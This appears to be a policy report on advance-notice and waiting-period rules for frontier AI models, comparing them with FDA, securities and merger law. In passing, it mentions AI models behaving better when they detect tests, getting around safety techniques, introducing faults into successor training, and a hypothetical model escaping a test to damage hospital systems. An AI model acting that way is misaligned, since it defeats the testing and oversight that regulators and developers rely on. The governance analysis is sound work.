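On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed legally requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it to develop the next one (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without human help.

His wider plan would also move notice earlier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises it as requiring a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use. Under the plan, government or licensed private testers could block internal training as well as releases.

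Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment, and may lengthen it. Safety and security staff can use the model during that time. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

Suppose Tarn finishes training Tarn 3 on 1 March. A 14-day wait would end on 15 March, a 60-day wait on 30 April and a 90-day wait on 30 May. Tarn spends two weeks on tests and sends the agency its file on 15 March. On 28 March, the agency discovers that Tarn 3 can break into hospital software, and perhaps into Tarn's own training systems. Under the 14-day wait, the model could already have been working on Tarn 4 for 13 days. Under the 60-day wait, Tarn would have 33 days to fix the problem before the wait ended.

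The wait would do less to slow AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model of how fast AI might advance. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37, both much less than the extra year or two whose benefits Amodei had written about in September. The delays were short because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly less capable. The exact figures depend on a speculative forecast, but this explanation for the short delays is convincing.

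Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically, that reaching the capabilities he fears would take six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

Sixty days is much more useful as time for a review, but someone outside the company has to receive the file near the start. The rule would also have to cover early versions, because Anthropic's 14 days run from the end of training and its staff started out using an early version of Mythos Preview.

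Anthropic has also delayed pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. In his essay, which is the company's own statement on the matter, Amodei called the delay a precaution, said no security incident had prompted it, and said it could grow. Anthropic has separately paused general releases until it improves its misuse classifiers. These steps put Anthropic at a disadvantage in a close race, but it chose when to announce them and can reverse them without asking anyone.

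### Regulatory capture and trade secrets

David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that start-ups couldn't afford to follow its rules. He described the requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A business that adapts a small model for its own staff would be exempt. VandeHei and Allen report that safety advocates reply differently, saying small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and alter them.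 That may be true, but it supports covering the companies Sacks wants to protect. The exemption makes sense for notices of internal use because the main worry is about the most capable models.

Sacks's point is stronger for audits and embedded evaluators, which cost a small company a larger share of its revenue, than for a wait before research use. Such a wait is a serious setback for the company with the best new model, although a newcomer with no good earlier model to fall back on could suffer more.

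Sacks prefers product liability, which lets people sue over harm from defective products, to an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Notice doesn't require approval, so a country could combine it with liability. Liability also fits poorly when a model isn't yet a product, and a victim may never find out which company's test caused the damage. Sacks also argues that safety is up to developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The safety of internal use was already largely up to OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

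Trade secrets are a more practical problem, because a competitor could learn from an internal notice, months in advance, what a company has built and how it speeds up research. But an agency judging whether Tarn 3 is safe to use internally mostly needs to know what the model can do, which systems it can reach and who monitors it, and rarely how Tarn trained it. Anthropic already removes details of its training methods and partners from the risk reports it publishes. Its embedded evaluators can probably learn far more than a brief notice would contain.

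The risk of theft from the agency is harder to remove. Officials could read the most sensitive test results at the company instead of keeping copies, though this would make it harder for specialists in different agencies to work on them together.

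## Drug and device regulation: which product changes need notice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts changes to approved drugs by how much harm they could do. A drug company needs FDA's approval for a major change, must notify FDA of a moderate one before selling the changed drug, and can wait until its annual report to disclose a minor one. AI developers update their models often, and sorting those updates in a similar way could spare an AI regulator from reading a full file on each one. FDA's way of deciding whether a new product is safe would be much harder to copy.

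### Tiers for drugs

FDA's approval of a drug covers the details in the company's new drug application (NDA), including the ingredients, the manufacturing process and the label. The company must notify FDA of every later change to those details, unless the application already allows for it. Under section 314.70 of the federal drug regulations, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (eCFR), the type of notice depends on the change's potential to harm the drug's quality, strength or purity in ways that matter for safety or effectiveness.

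| Tier | Potential for harm | Example in the regulation | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Substantial | A new way of sterilising the drug | Get FDA's approval before selling the changed drug |
| Moderate, with a wait | Moderate | Equipment of a different design for making a protein drug, with the same process | Notify FDA and wait 30 days |
| Moderate, without a wait | In a category FDA has exempted from the wait | A stronger warning on the label | Notify FDA, then sell at once |
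| Minor | Minimal | Removing an ingredient that affects only the colour | Describe the change in the next annual report |

The company first decides which tier a change belongs in, and FDA can correct that decision. If FDA replies within the 30 days that the change is major or the file is incomplete, the company must hold back the changed drug. Otherwise, the company can start selling it after 30 days while FDA finishes its review. FDA can still reject a manufacturing change later and order the company to stop distributing the changed drug.

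A drug company can strengthen a warning at once because a delay would leave patients at risk. Diana Levine lost part of an arm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Wyeth argued that it couldn't change a label FDA had approved, but the US Supreme Court held that it could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA. A notice rule for AI should likewise let developers fix safety problems immediately, so that they can't blame the regulator if they leave a known danger in place.

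A company can also start a drug's first human trial without FDA's explicit approval. It sends FDA its laboratory and animal results, and may begin 30 days later unless FDA puts the trial on hold.

In 1937, a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze, after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. More than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, recounts that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety but gave FDA only 60 days to reject a drug. If FDA did not reject it in that time, the company could sell it. When an American company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, this system kept the drug off the market largely because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Meanwhile, the drug caused thousands of birth defects in other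 countries. A 1962 law gave FDA 180 days and required its explicit approval before a drug could be sold.

### Devices: a notification that works as clearance

Many medical devices reach the market through a 510(k) notification. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) requires the maker to notify FDA at least 90 days before marketing the device. The maker must also show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

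Despite the name, a premarket notification works as a request for approval. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) refers to makers having to "submit and obtain FDA clearance". FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to answer questions. If FDA hasn't answered after 90 days, the maker still can't sell the device. A law that required "notification" of AI models would need to state what happens if the agency doesn't reply.

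A device maker must file a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", according to the regulation on FindLaw. Because the regulation says "could", expecting the change to turn out well doesn't exempt the maker from filing.

Under FDA's 2016 draft guidance on software changes, a maker usually didn't need a new 510(k) for an update that only improved security or only restored the software to its last cleared version, according to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists. The maker probably did need one if the update could create a dangerous situation, called for a new way of controlling a risk, or affected how the device worked for patients.

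Comparing a device with an older one saves work, but it can miss dangers that the older one didn't have. In 2010 DePuy recalled its ASR metal hip implants, which surgeons had put into about 93,000 patients worldwide. FDA had cleared the version sold in the United States through a 510(k), without a clinical trial. The EU's Code of Practice carries a similar risk when it sets lighter requirements for an AI model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

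Of the 903 AI medical devices on FDA's list in August 2024, 877 had come through the 510(k) route, and in almost a quarter of submissions the maker reported no clinical performance study (RAPS (2025)). The software vendor IntuitionLabs puts the share of AI devices ever recalled at only 5–6%, mostly because of software bugs. However, *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, points out that FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, so some devices may have become worse without anyone reporting it.

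### Agreeing on changes in advance

FDA reviews a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. That assumption doesn't suit software that its maker expects to retrain. FDA therefore lets makers of AI devices submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the planned changes without filing again.

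FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects, including benefits and risks

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024) limits a plan to changes that keep the device within its intended use, and recommends that they be few, specific and testable. If an update fails the agreed tests, the maker can't release it under the plan. A maker that departs from the plan may be selling an illegal device, which FDA can seize or ask a court to block.

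One of FDA's examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as it still catches nearly as many real emergencies. In one version, the retrained software can also predict an emergency before it begins. The maker wants to add this ability to the device's approved uses, but the plan contains no tests for it, so the maker must file again.

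AI developers also discover abilities they hadn't planned. But while a device maker has a commercial reason to tell FDA about a useful new ability, Tarn would have little commercial reason to disclose that Tarn 3 had become better at hacking hospitals. A change plan for AI models should therefore require notice whenever tests reveal a dangerous ability, whether or not the developer intends to sell it.

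A change in who uses a device can also require a new filing. In another example, the maker of software that helps doctors assess skin lesions can add two smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's requirements, but must file again before offering a version directly to patients. Even if the software analyses the same pictures, patients could misunderstand the results in ways that doctors wouldn't.

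IMVARIA makes Fibresolve, software that analyses chest scans to help diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The company used an authorised plan to add the patient's age, sex and lung capacity to the software's inputs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. The new version identified 44.6% of the patients who had the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled it out in 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

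The plan required the new version to meet the same minimum standards as the original, identifying more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly ruling it out in more than 80% of the others. It could perform worse than the original, but by no more than ten percentage points. That margin is generous, because in a large enough study, an update that missed five more of every 100 patients with the disease could still pass. Some of the paper's authors work for IMVARIA, but the tests the company had to pass are public.

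Few makers have adopted these plans, and most instead file again when they make a significant change. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a plan. The study she describes couldn't identify why adoption was low. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share in a different sample, 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%).

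The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A vague description could cover almost any later update.

### Sorting updates to an AI model

Suppose an AI agency uses FDA's drug tiers, and Tarn files notice of four changes on 1 October 2027:

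| Change | Likely tier | Earliest launch |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn 4, a new flagship model | A new product, which needs its own approval | When the agency consents |
| A fine-tune of Tarn 3 that adds hacking skill | Major | When the agency consents |
| Longer context, so that Tarn 3 can take in more text at once | Moderate, with a wait | 31 October |
| A bug fix | Minor | 1 October, with a line in the annual report |

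Tarn 4 is the easiest release to classify if Tarn trains it from scratch. A newly trained model is much like a drug with a different active ingredient, which FDA treats as a different drug. But if Tarn makes Tarn 4 by training Tarn 3 further, an AI regulator can learn very little from the name alone and would do better to look at how much the model's abilities have changed.

Tarn would put the fine-tune, a round of extra training on specialised data, in the major tier only if it knew how the training had changed the model. Training the model to repair faulty code might accidentally make it better at attacking code. Drug companies must assess the effects of a manufacturing change before distributing the drug made with the change, and AI developers could have a similar duty. Under that duty, Tarn would run a short set of tests for dangerous abilities on every fine-tune before choosing a tier.

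Longer context, a seemingly harmless change, might let Tarn 3 examine all of a hospital's software at once instead of in pieces. A user could also fill a long prompt with examples that weaken the model's safeguards. If the agency needs 13 days to discover that longer context makes break-ins easier, it will find out on 14 October and can then move the change to the major tier, 17 days before launch.

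Even a bug fix can matter if the bug made the model's attacks fail. Most fixes won't have that effect and belong in the annual report. A fix that strengthens a safeguard is more like a stronger drug warning, so Tarn should tell the agency and release it immediately. *Certified Safe* takes a similar approach to safety training after a model's launch. The developer would notify the regulator, which could rerun some tests, but customers would normally keep access.

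These tiers would be more useful than a single test for whether a change needs a new report, such as the FRONTIER Act's "substantial modification". The agency could let Tarn go ahead with longer context after 30 days but require consent for the hacking fine-tune.

A change plan could reduce the paperwork further. Suppose the agency lets Tarn retrain Tarn 3 every month without notice, as long as its success rate on a hacking test stays within 10 percentage points of the rate for the version the agency first examined. If the rate rises by four points a month, the third update is 12 points above the original, and Tarn has to file. If the plan compared each update only with the previous one, Tarn might never have to file. To avoid this, FDA's guidance has makers compare a changed device with both the original and the latest version.

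The plan would still miss abilities that nobody thought to test, so the agency should give the plan an expiry date and periodically review the whole model.

### Would an FDA for AI work?

Proposals for an FDA-style regulator go beyond deciding which changes need notice and would require approval for the model itself. *Safe Before Sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, draws on the FDA's experience to argue that developers should have to prove their models safe and that oversight should continue throughout a model's life.

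Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful about copying the FDA's approach directly, because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and many companies may contribute to one AI system. They think better testing and experience with other kinds of regulation could make approval more workable later.

*Certified Safe* proposes the most detailed scheme of the three and draws more on aircraft certification than on FDA regulation. A developer planning to use more than 10^26 FLOP would need permission before training. It would have to predict the model's abilities at several points during training, and exceeding the predictions could lead to a pause. The developer and the regulator would then agree on a list of safety requirements and a test for each. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating where and how the developer could deploy it.

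This would give the regulator far more warning than any notice rule. The larger version of Tarn 3 would need permission before training starts on 1 February. The original size would probably fall outside the scheme, although the regulator could make exceptions for unusual designs. *Certified Safe* counts the declining usefulness of a fixed compute threshold among the most serious obstacles to its plan.

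Another serious obstacle is deciding what a developer has to prove about a model. In a trial of a cancer drug, the company and FDA can agree beforehand to measure how long patients live. AI has no agreed measure of this kind. A regulator can require a low score on a hacking test, but passing it doesn't show that the model is safe in other respects, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a model could cause harm. According to *Certified Safe*, both listing the requirements and proving that a model meets them need much more research.

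Companies can also cheat on tests. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Even an honest AI company could give a regulator misleading results, because models may behave better when they detect a test.

FDA also judges a product against an intended use. Doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, but the company has to show that it works for at least one condition. A general-purpose model may both write software and answer medical questions, so the regulator can't weigh its benefits and risks for one group of patients. FDA's past decisions offer little guidance, because none of the 1,614 AI devices on its list used generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

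The approval scheme in *Certified Safe* deals with part of this problem by approving a model for a particular setting, such as use by a company's own staff. That would work better for a preview limited to a dozen partners than for a public app, where users will always find purposes the developer didn't foresee.

Review time is also a problem. FDA takes six to ten months to review a new drug application. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, so a review of Fable 5 lasting that long would have ended well after the company had a better model. An AI agency would have to work much faster than FDA, with less settled science to rely on.

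Some AI models are easier to recall than any drug. In 1937 FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the poisonous medicine, and they recovered 234 gallons of it. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for every customer within hours of receiving the government's letter. But inspectors could not recover Tarn 3's weights after Tarn publishes them on 1 September. The 30-day drug tier is tolerable because the agency can still stop a change after staying silent, but that power would be of very little use once the weights were public. Publishing weights therefore belongs in the major tier even if the model hasn't changed.

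## Securities and merger law: material events and waiting periods

US securities law requires publicly traded companies to tell investors about important events, usually after they happen. Merger law is a closer model for an AI rule because it requires companies to notify the government before a large deal and then normally wait 30 days. Securities law also affects some releases directly, now that Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq. The company may have to give Nasdaq ten minutes' notice before it announces a major new model.

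### What investors need to know

Much of securities law depends on whether a fact is material, which means roughly that a reasonable investor would care about it. The US Supreme Court set the standard in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute about what shareholders needed to know before voting on a takeover. An omitted fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely have viewed its disclosure as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available", wording the Court repeated in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011).

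Materiality is harder to judge for events that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had denied three times that it was discussing a merger, and then announced one. Shareholders who had sold before the announcement sued. The Supreme Court held that whether the talks were material depended on both the probability of the merger and its magnitude for the company.

Suppose Tarn is publicly traded and has quarterly revenue of $1 billion. Just before general access, its testers find that Tarn 3 can break into hospital software. Tarn's lawyers estimate a 10% chance of an attack that would cost the company $600 million in damages and lost sales.

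0.10 × $600 million = $60 million

That is 6% of a quarter's revenue. Accountants often use 5% as a rough first test of whether an amount is material, though the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warns companies not to rely on it alone. Tarn should probably treat the finding as material. But Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). For a company of that size, the same expected loss would be about 0.35% of quarterly revenue, and its lawyers might reasonably decide that investors didn't need to know, even though the danger to patients would be the same.

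A release can also be material without being dangerous. A cheaper Tarn 3 with no new abilities would matter a great deal to investors if it were likely to double Tarn's sales, but a safety agency could ignore it.

Courts weigh probability and magnitude less mechanically than this. In the *Matrixx* case, the maker of a cold remedy argued that it didn't have to disclose reports of users losing their sense of smell because the reports weren't statistically significant. The Court declined to adopt that rule. Tarn likewise couldn't dismiss an alarming test result just because the result had appeared only a few times.

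A company must disclose a material fact when a form or rule requires it, or when silence would make the company's earlier statements misleading. Materiality alone doesn't create a duty to disclose, so Basic could have answered questions about the merger with "no comment".

### Form 8-K and the cyberattack rule

Listed companies use Form 8-K to report major events between their quarterly reports. The SEC's list of events includes bankruptcies, large acquisitions and the departure of a chief executive, but not product launches. Most reports are due within four business days after the event.

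If an AI law used this deadline, Tarn would have to report its general release of Tuesday 1 June by Monday 7 June. An agency that needs 13 days would then find the danger to hospitals on 20 June, 19 days after access opened. Even the state laws require a report sooner, by release day.

Form 8-K is a better template for triggers because it lists specific events. A company's lawyers can check such a list much more easily than decide whether something is "important". An AI law could also name events, such as giving a new group of users access to a model or publishing its weights.

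Since December 2023, the form has included an item on cyberattacks. A company must report an attack within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. It can leave out technical details that would hinder its response. The item covers attacks that put the company's own systems or data at risk, so Tarn might not have to file if its model escaped a test and damaged only a hospital's computers.

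The US Attorney General can postpone the report if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days and can be extended by another 30, then by 60 more in extraordinary national security cases. This is sensible because someone outside the company decides whether secrecy is necessary. An AI rule could improve on it by requiring the company to send the file to the agency immediately and postponing only the public version.

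### Ten minutes' notice to the stock exchange

Stock exchanges do require advance notice. Nasdaq requires companies to alert it at least ten minutes before publishing certain material news between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. New York time, according to the rule quoted in the Securities Law Blog's *NASDAQ Issues New FAQ On MarketWatch News Submittals* (2024). If they publish overnight, they must tell Nasdaq by 6:50 a.m.

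Posner writes in *Nasdaq files proposed rule change related to notice of release* that the rule covers acquisitions, changes in senior management and anything that requires a Form 8-K. Nasdaq's list also includes new products, so the rule would probably apply to a new Claude model that could move Anthropic's share price.

Akin Gump's *Nasdaq Now Requires Notification 10 Minutes Prior to Releasing Material Information* explains that the notice lets Nasdaq consider a temporary trading halt. During a halt, investors can read the news before anyone trades at an outdated price. Ten minutes is enough because Nasdaq only has to judge whether the news will move the price, and it can halt trading on its own. An AI agency, by contrast, has to work out whether a model is dangerous, and hospitals may then need weeks to install fixes.

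Nasdaq also lets companies keep some material events from the public, for example if early publication would harm a legitimate business plan and the company can keep the matter confidential. They must still tell Nasdaq about these events if it asks. Tarn could similarly keep an unreleased model secret from competitors while answering an agency's questions about it.

### Mergers: a wait that ends in silence

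Before 1976, the US government often had to challenge mergers after the companies had combined. It took 17 years to undo El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of a rival pipeline company. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act now requires the parties to a large deal to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before they close it.

Since February 2026, the minimum size for a reportable deal has been $133.9 million, up from $126.4 million in 2025 and $50 million originally (Kelley Drye, *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026*, 2026). Deals above $535.5 million are reportable whatever the size of the parties (Mondaq, *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds & Fees Announced*, 2026). For a deal between those two figures, the companies have to file only when the larger has $267.8 million or more in sales or assets and the smaller has $26.8 million or more. Some types of deal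 are exempt.

After filing, the companies normally wait 30 days. If the agencies have serious concerns, they can send a "second request" for more documents and data, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. To stop the deal, the agencies generally have to persuade a judge. If they do nothing, the companies can go ahead.

In the year to September 2023, companies reported 1,805 deals, and the agencies sent second requests in 37 of them, about 2%. Most deals therefore get only a quick screening. An AI agency would have far fewer filings and could examine a much larger share of them.

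Suppose Tarn files notice of general access on 28 April under similar rules. The agency finds the danger to hospitals on 11 May, 17 days before the wait ends, and asks for more test results. If Tarn finishes answering on 28 June, the new wait ends on 28 July, eight weeks after its planned launch. Tarn controls part of this delay, so it has a reason to answer quickly.

A buyer that expects a second request can also withdraw and resubmit its filing, which gives the agencies another 30 days without the burden of a full investigation. The agencies can't force the buyer to do this, but the extension Khan suggests for CAISI's tests would serve a similar purpose without the developer's agreement.

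The agencies can still sue over a deal they didn't challenge at first, but they may struggle to undo it once it is complete. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued to reverse the purchase in 2020 and lost in 2025. Regulators could more easily enforce a late objection to an AI model, but only until the developer published the weights.

### Futures exchanges that certify their own products

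A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. A US exchange can launch a new one by certifying to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) that the contract complies with the law. The exchange must get the filing to the CFTC by the start of business on the last business day before trading begins. The CFTC can suspend the listing while it investigates a false certification or tries to change the contract's terms.

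An exchange must normally give the CFTC ten business days' notice before changing its rules. The CFTC can stay a change for up to 90 days if it is novel or complex, if the exchange hasn't explained it properly, or if it may conflict with the law.

| If Tarn files on Friday 28 May | Earliest general access | When the agency finds the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Notice as for a new contract | 1 June, after a public holiday | 10 June, nine days after access opens |
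| Notice as for a rule change | 14 June | 10 June, in time for a stay |

Two Chicago exchanges certified bitcoin futures on 1 December 2017, and one opened trading nine days later. Both had already discussed the contracts with CFTC staff and agreed to changes, including larger deposits from traders. As with GPT-5.6, the informal talks gave officials more influence than the formal rule did.

Self-certification suits an agency with few staff, because the company has to make a specific statement and can be penalized if it is false. But the exchange certifies that a contract meets a statute's requirements. No comparable requirements exist for a safe AI model, so Tarn could honestly certify that it had run the usual tests and still miss the danger to hospitals.

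### What an AI rule could borrow

Merger law separates the duty to notify from the question of whether a deal is legal. The government can challenge deals that fall below the filing threshold, and in 2014 it won a case against the software company Bazaarvoice over an acquisition the company hadn't needed to report. This power makes a fixed threshold much less risky. An AI law could likewise set a simple compute threshold for notice while letting officials act against a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous. It should also copy the rule against structuring a deal to avoid filing, or a developer might split one training run into two to stay under the threshold.

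The FTC adjusts its thresholds every year in line with gross national product, so they usually rise. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) notes that recessions are the exception. A compute threshold may need to fall instead. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as in the example in Anthropic's safety policy, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027. A threshold lowered to match would cover the original Tarn 3, at 3.6 × 10^25. It would also cover more companies as chips became cheaper, including some whose models were no longer close to the most capable, so the adjustment shouldn't be automatic.

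Merger filings are confidential and exempt from public records requests. An AI agency would need the same protection for the notices it receives, and strict rules on share trading, since an official who knew that Anthropic was about to release or withdraw a major model could make a lot of money by trading on that knowledge.

Companies that close a deal or take control before the waiting period ends can face fines of more than $50,000 a day. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million because a buyer had begun making decisions about the other company's drilling during that period. The AI equivalent would be letting customers use a model before the waiting period ended. A fine of $50,000 a day would hardly matter to Anthropic, which took in that much about every 23 seconds in the third quarter. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $10 million a day for violating an emergency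 order is closer to the right scale.

Filing fees could help too. Greenberg Traurig's *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds & Fees Announced* (2026) reports that merger filing fees range from $35,000 to $2.46 million. At the top rate, 40 model notices a year would raise about $98 million, close to Khan's estimate of the CAISI funding implied by the June draft of the Great American AI Act.

### What Anthropic tells investors about its models

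Companies selling shares must discuss the material factors that make the investment risky, according to WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that risks took up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's October prospectus, the document it published before selling shares to the public.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that the government could again restrict the company's models, as it did in June, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the filing as saying that future restrictions could last longer or cover other models. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the filing also cites the White House's framework for reviewing models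 before deployment, and warns that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic but not against similar rivals.

Some of the warnings would interest a safety regulator as much as an investor. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, and the company says that misaligned behaviour in internal use could introduce faults into the training of future models. It also says it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques. But these warnings are too general to help an official decide which model to examine next month.

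In the prospectus, Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft of the weights, and told investors that safety measures might slow its progress and revenue growth (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026)). The disclosure was reported on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei discussed the delay to the company's next model in his essay. Documents written for investors can therefore be a useful source for regulators.

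Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A commentary on The State of AI objects more broadly that securities rules assume the worst outcome is financial. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but shareholders can't protect anyone from those risks by selling their shares.

Still, the law gives companies a strong reason not to describe a known problem as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for stating in quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed, after it had found a flaw that exposed users' data. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. If Tarn's testers had found that Tarn 3 could break into hospital software, a warning that its models "could" one day help attackers might mislead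 investors in the same way. But Tarn could wait until its next quarterly report to correct the warning, perhaps weeks after the hospitals needed to know.

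## Which releases each trigger catches

Training compute is easy to measure and gives early warning of new flagship models, but it misses small models, many upgrades, and old models given new tools. Capability tests catch some of these if someone runs them. Requiring notice when either trigger applies would miss the fewest dangerous releases, and most of the extra notices could be a page long.

### Compute as a first filter

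*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using compute, while accepting that it is a crude measure of danger. More compute usually makes a model's predictions more accurate, which usually brings new abilities, which usually bring new risks, but all these links are loose. The advantages of compute are practical. The figure is available before training, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the model. It is also harder to game than a test score, because a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a worse model.

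Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, and tests would then determine which safeguards they need. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly carries out a thorough risk assessment only where contaminants exceed a set concentration.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that these thresholds are shortsighted because better data and training methods let small models overtake much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also points out that neither the US nor the EU justified the number it chose. She would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

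OpenAI's GPT-4.5 illustrates this criticism and its limits. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ranking the two models by compute would then put them in the wrong order for coding, but both are above the EU's threshold and below California's, so the error would not have changed how either rule treated them. A compute threshold doesn't have to rank models correctly, as long as few dangerous ones fall below it.

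### How many models are above the line

By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and it couldn't rule out that another 22 had reached that level. It estimated that two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had passed 10^26, though it called the second estimate speculative. Many developers don't publish their training compute. A regulator can ask them for it, but Epoch often has to estimate it from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

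For later years, the best guide is a forecast. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much compute developers would have and how they would divide it among models. These are their median estimates of the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% ranges:

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
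| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts a similar number of models above the higher threshold, about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Neither forecast counts every upgraded version of a model separately, and both include models that their developers may never sell in Europe.

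The medians imply 40 new models above the EU's threshold in 2027, or about one every nine days. An official could check 40 compute estimates in a few days, but reviewing 40 full model reports would seriously burden the AI Office.

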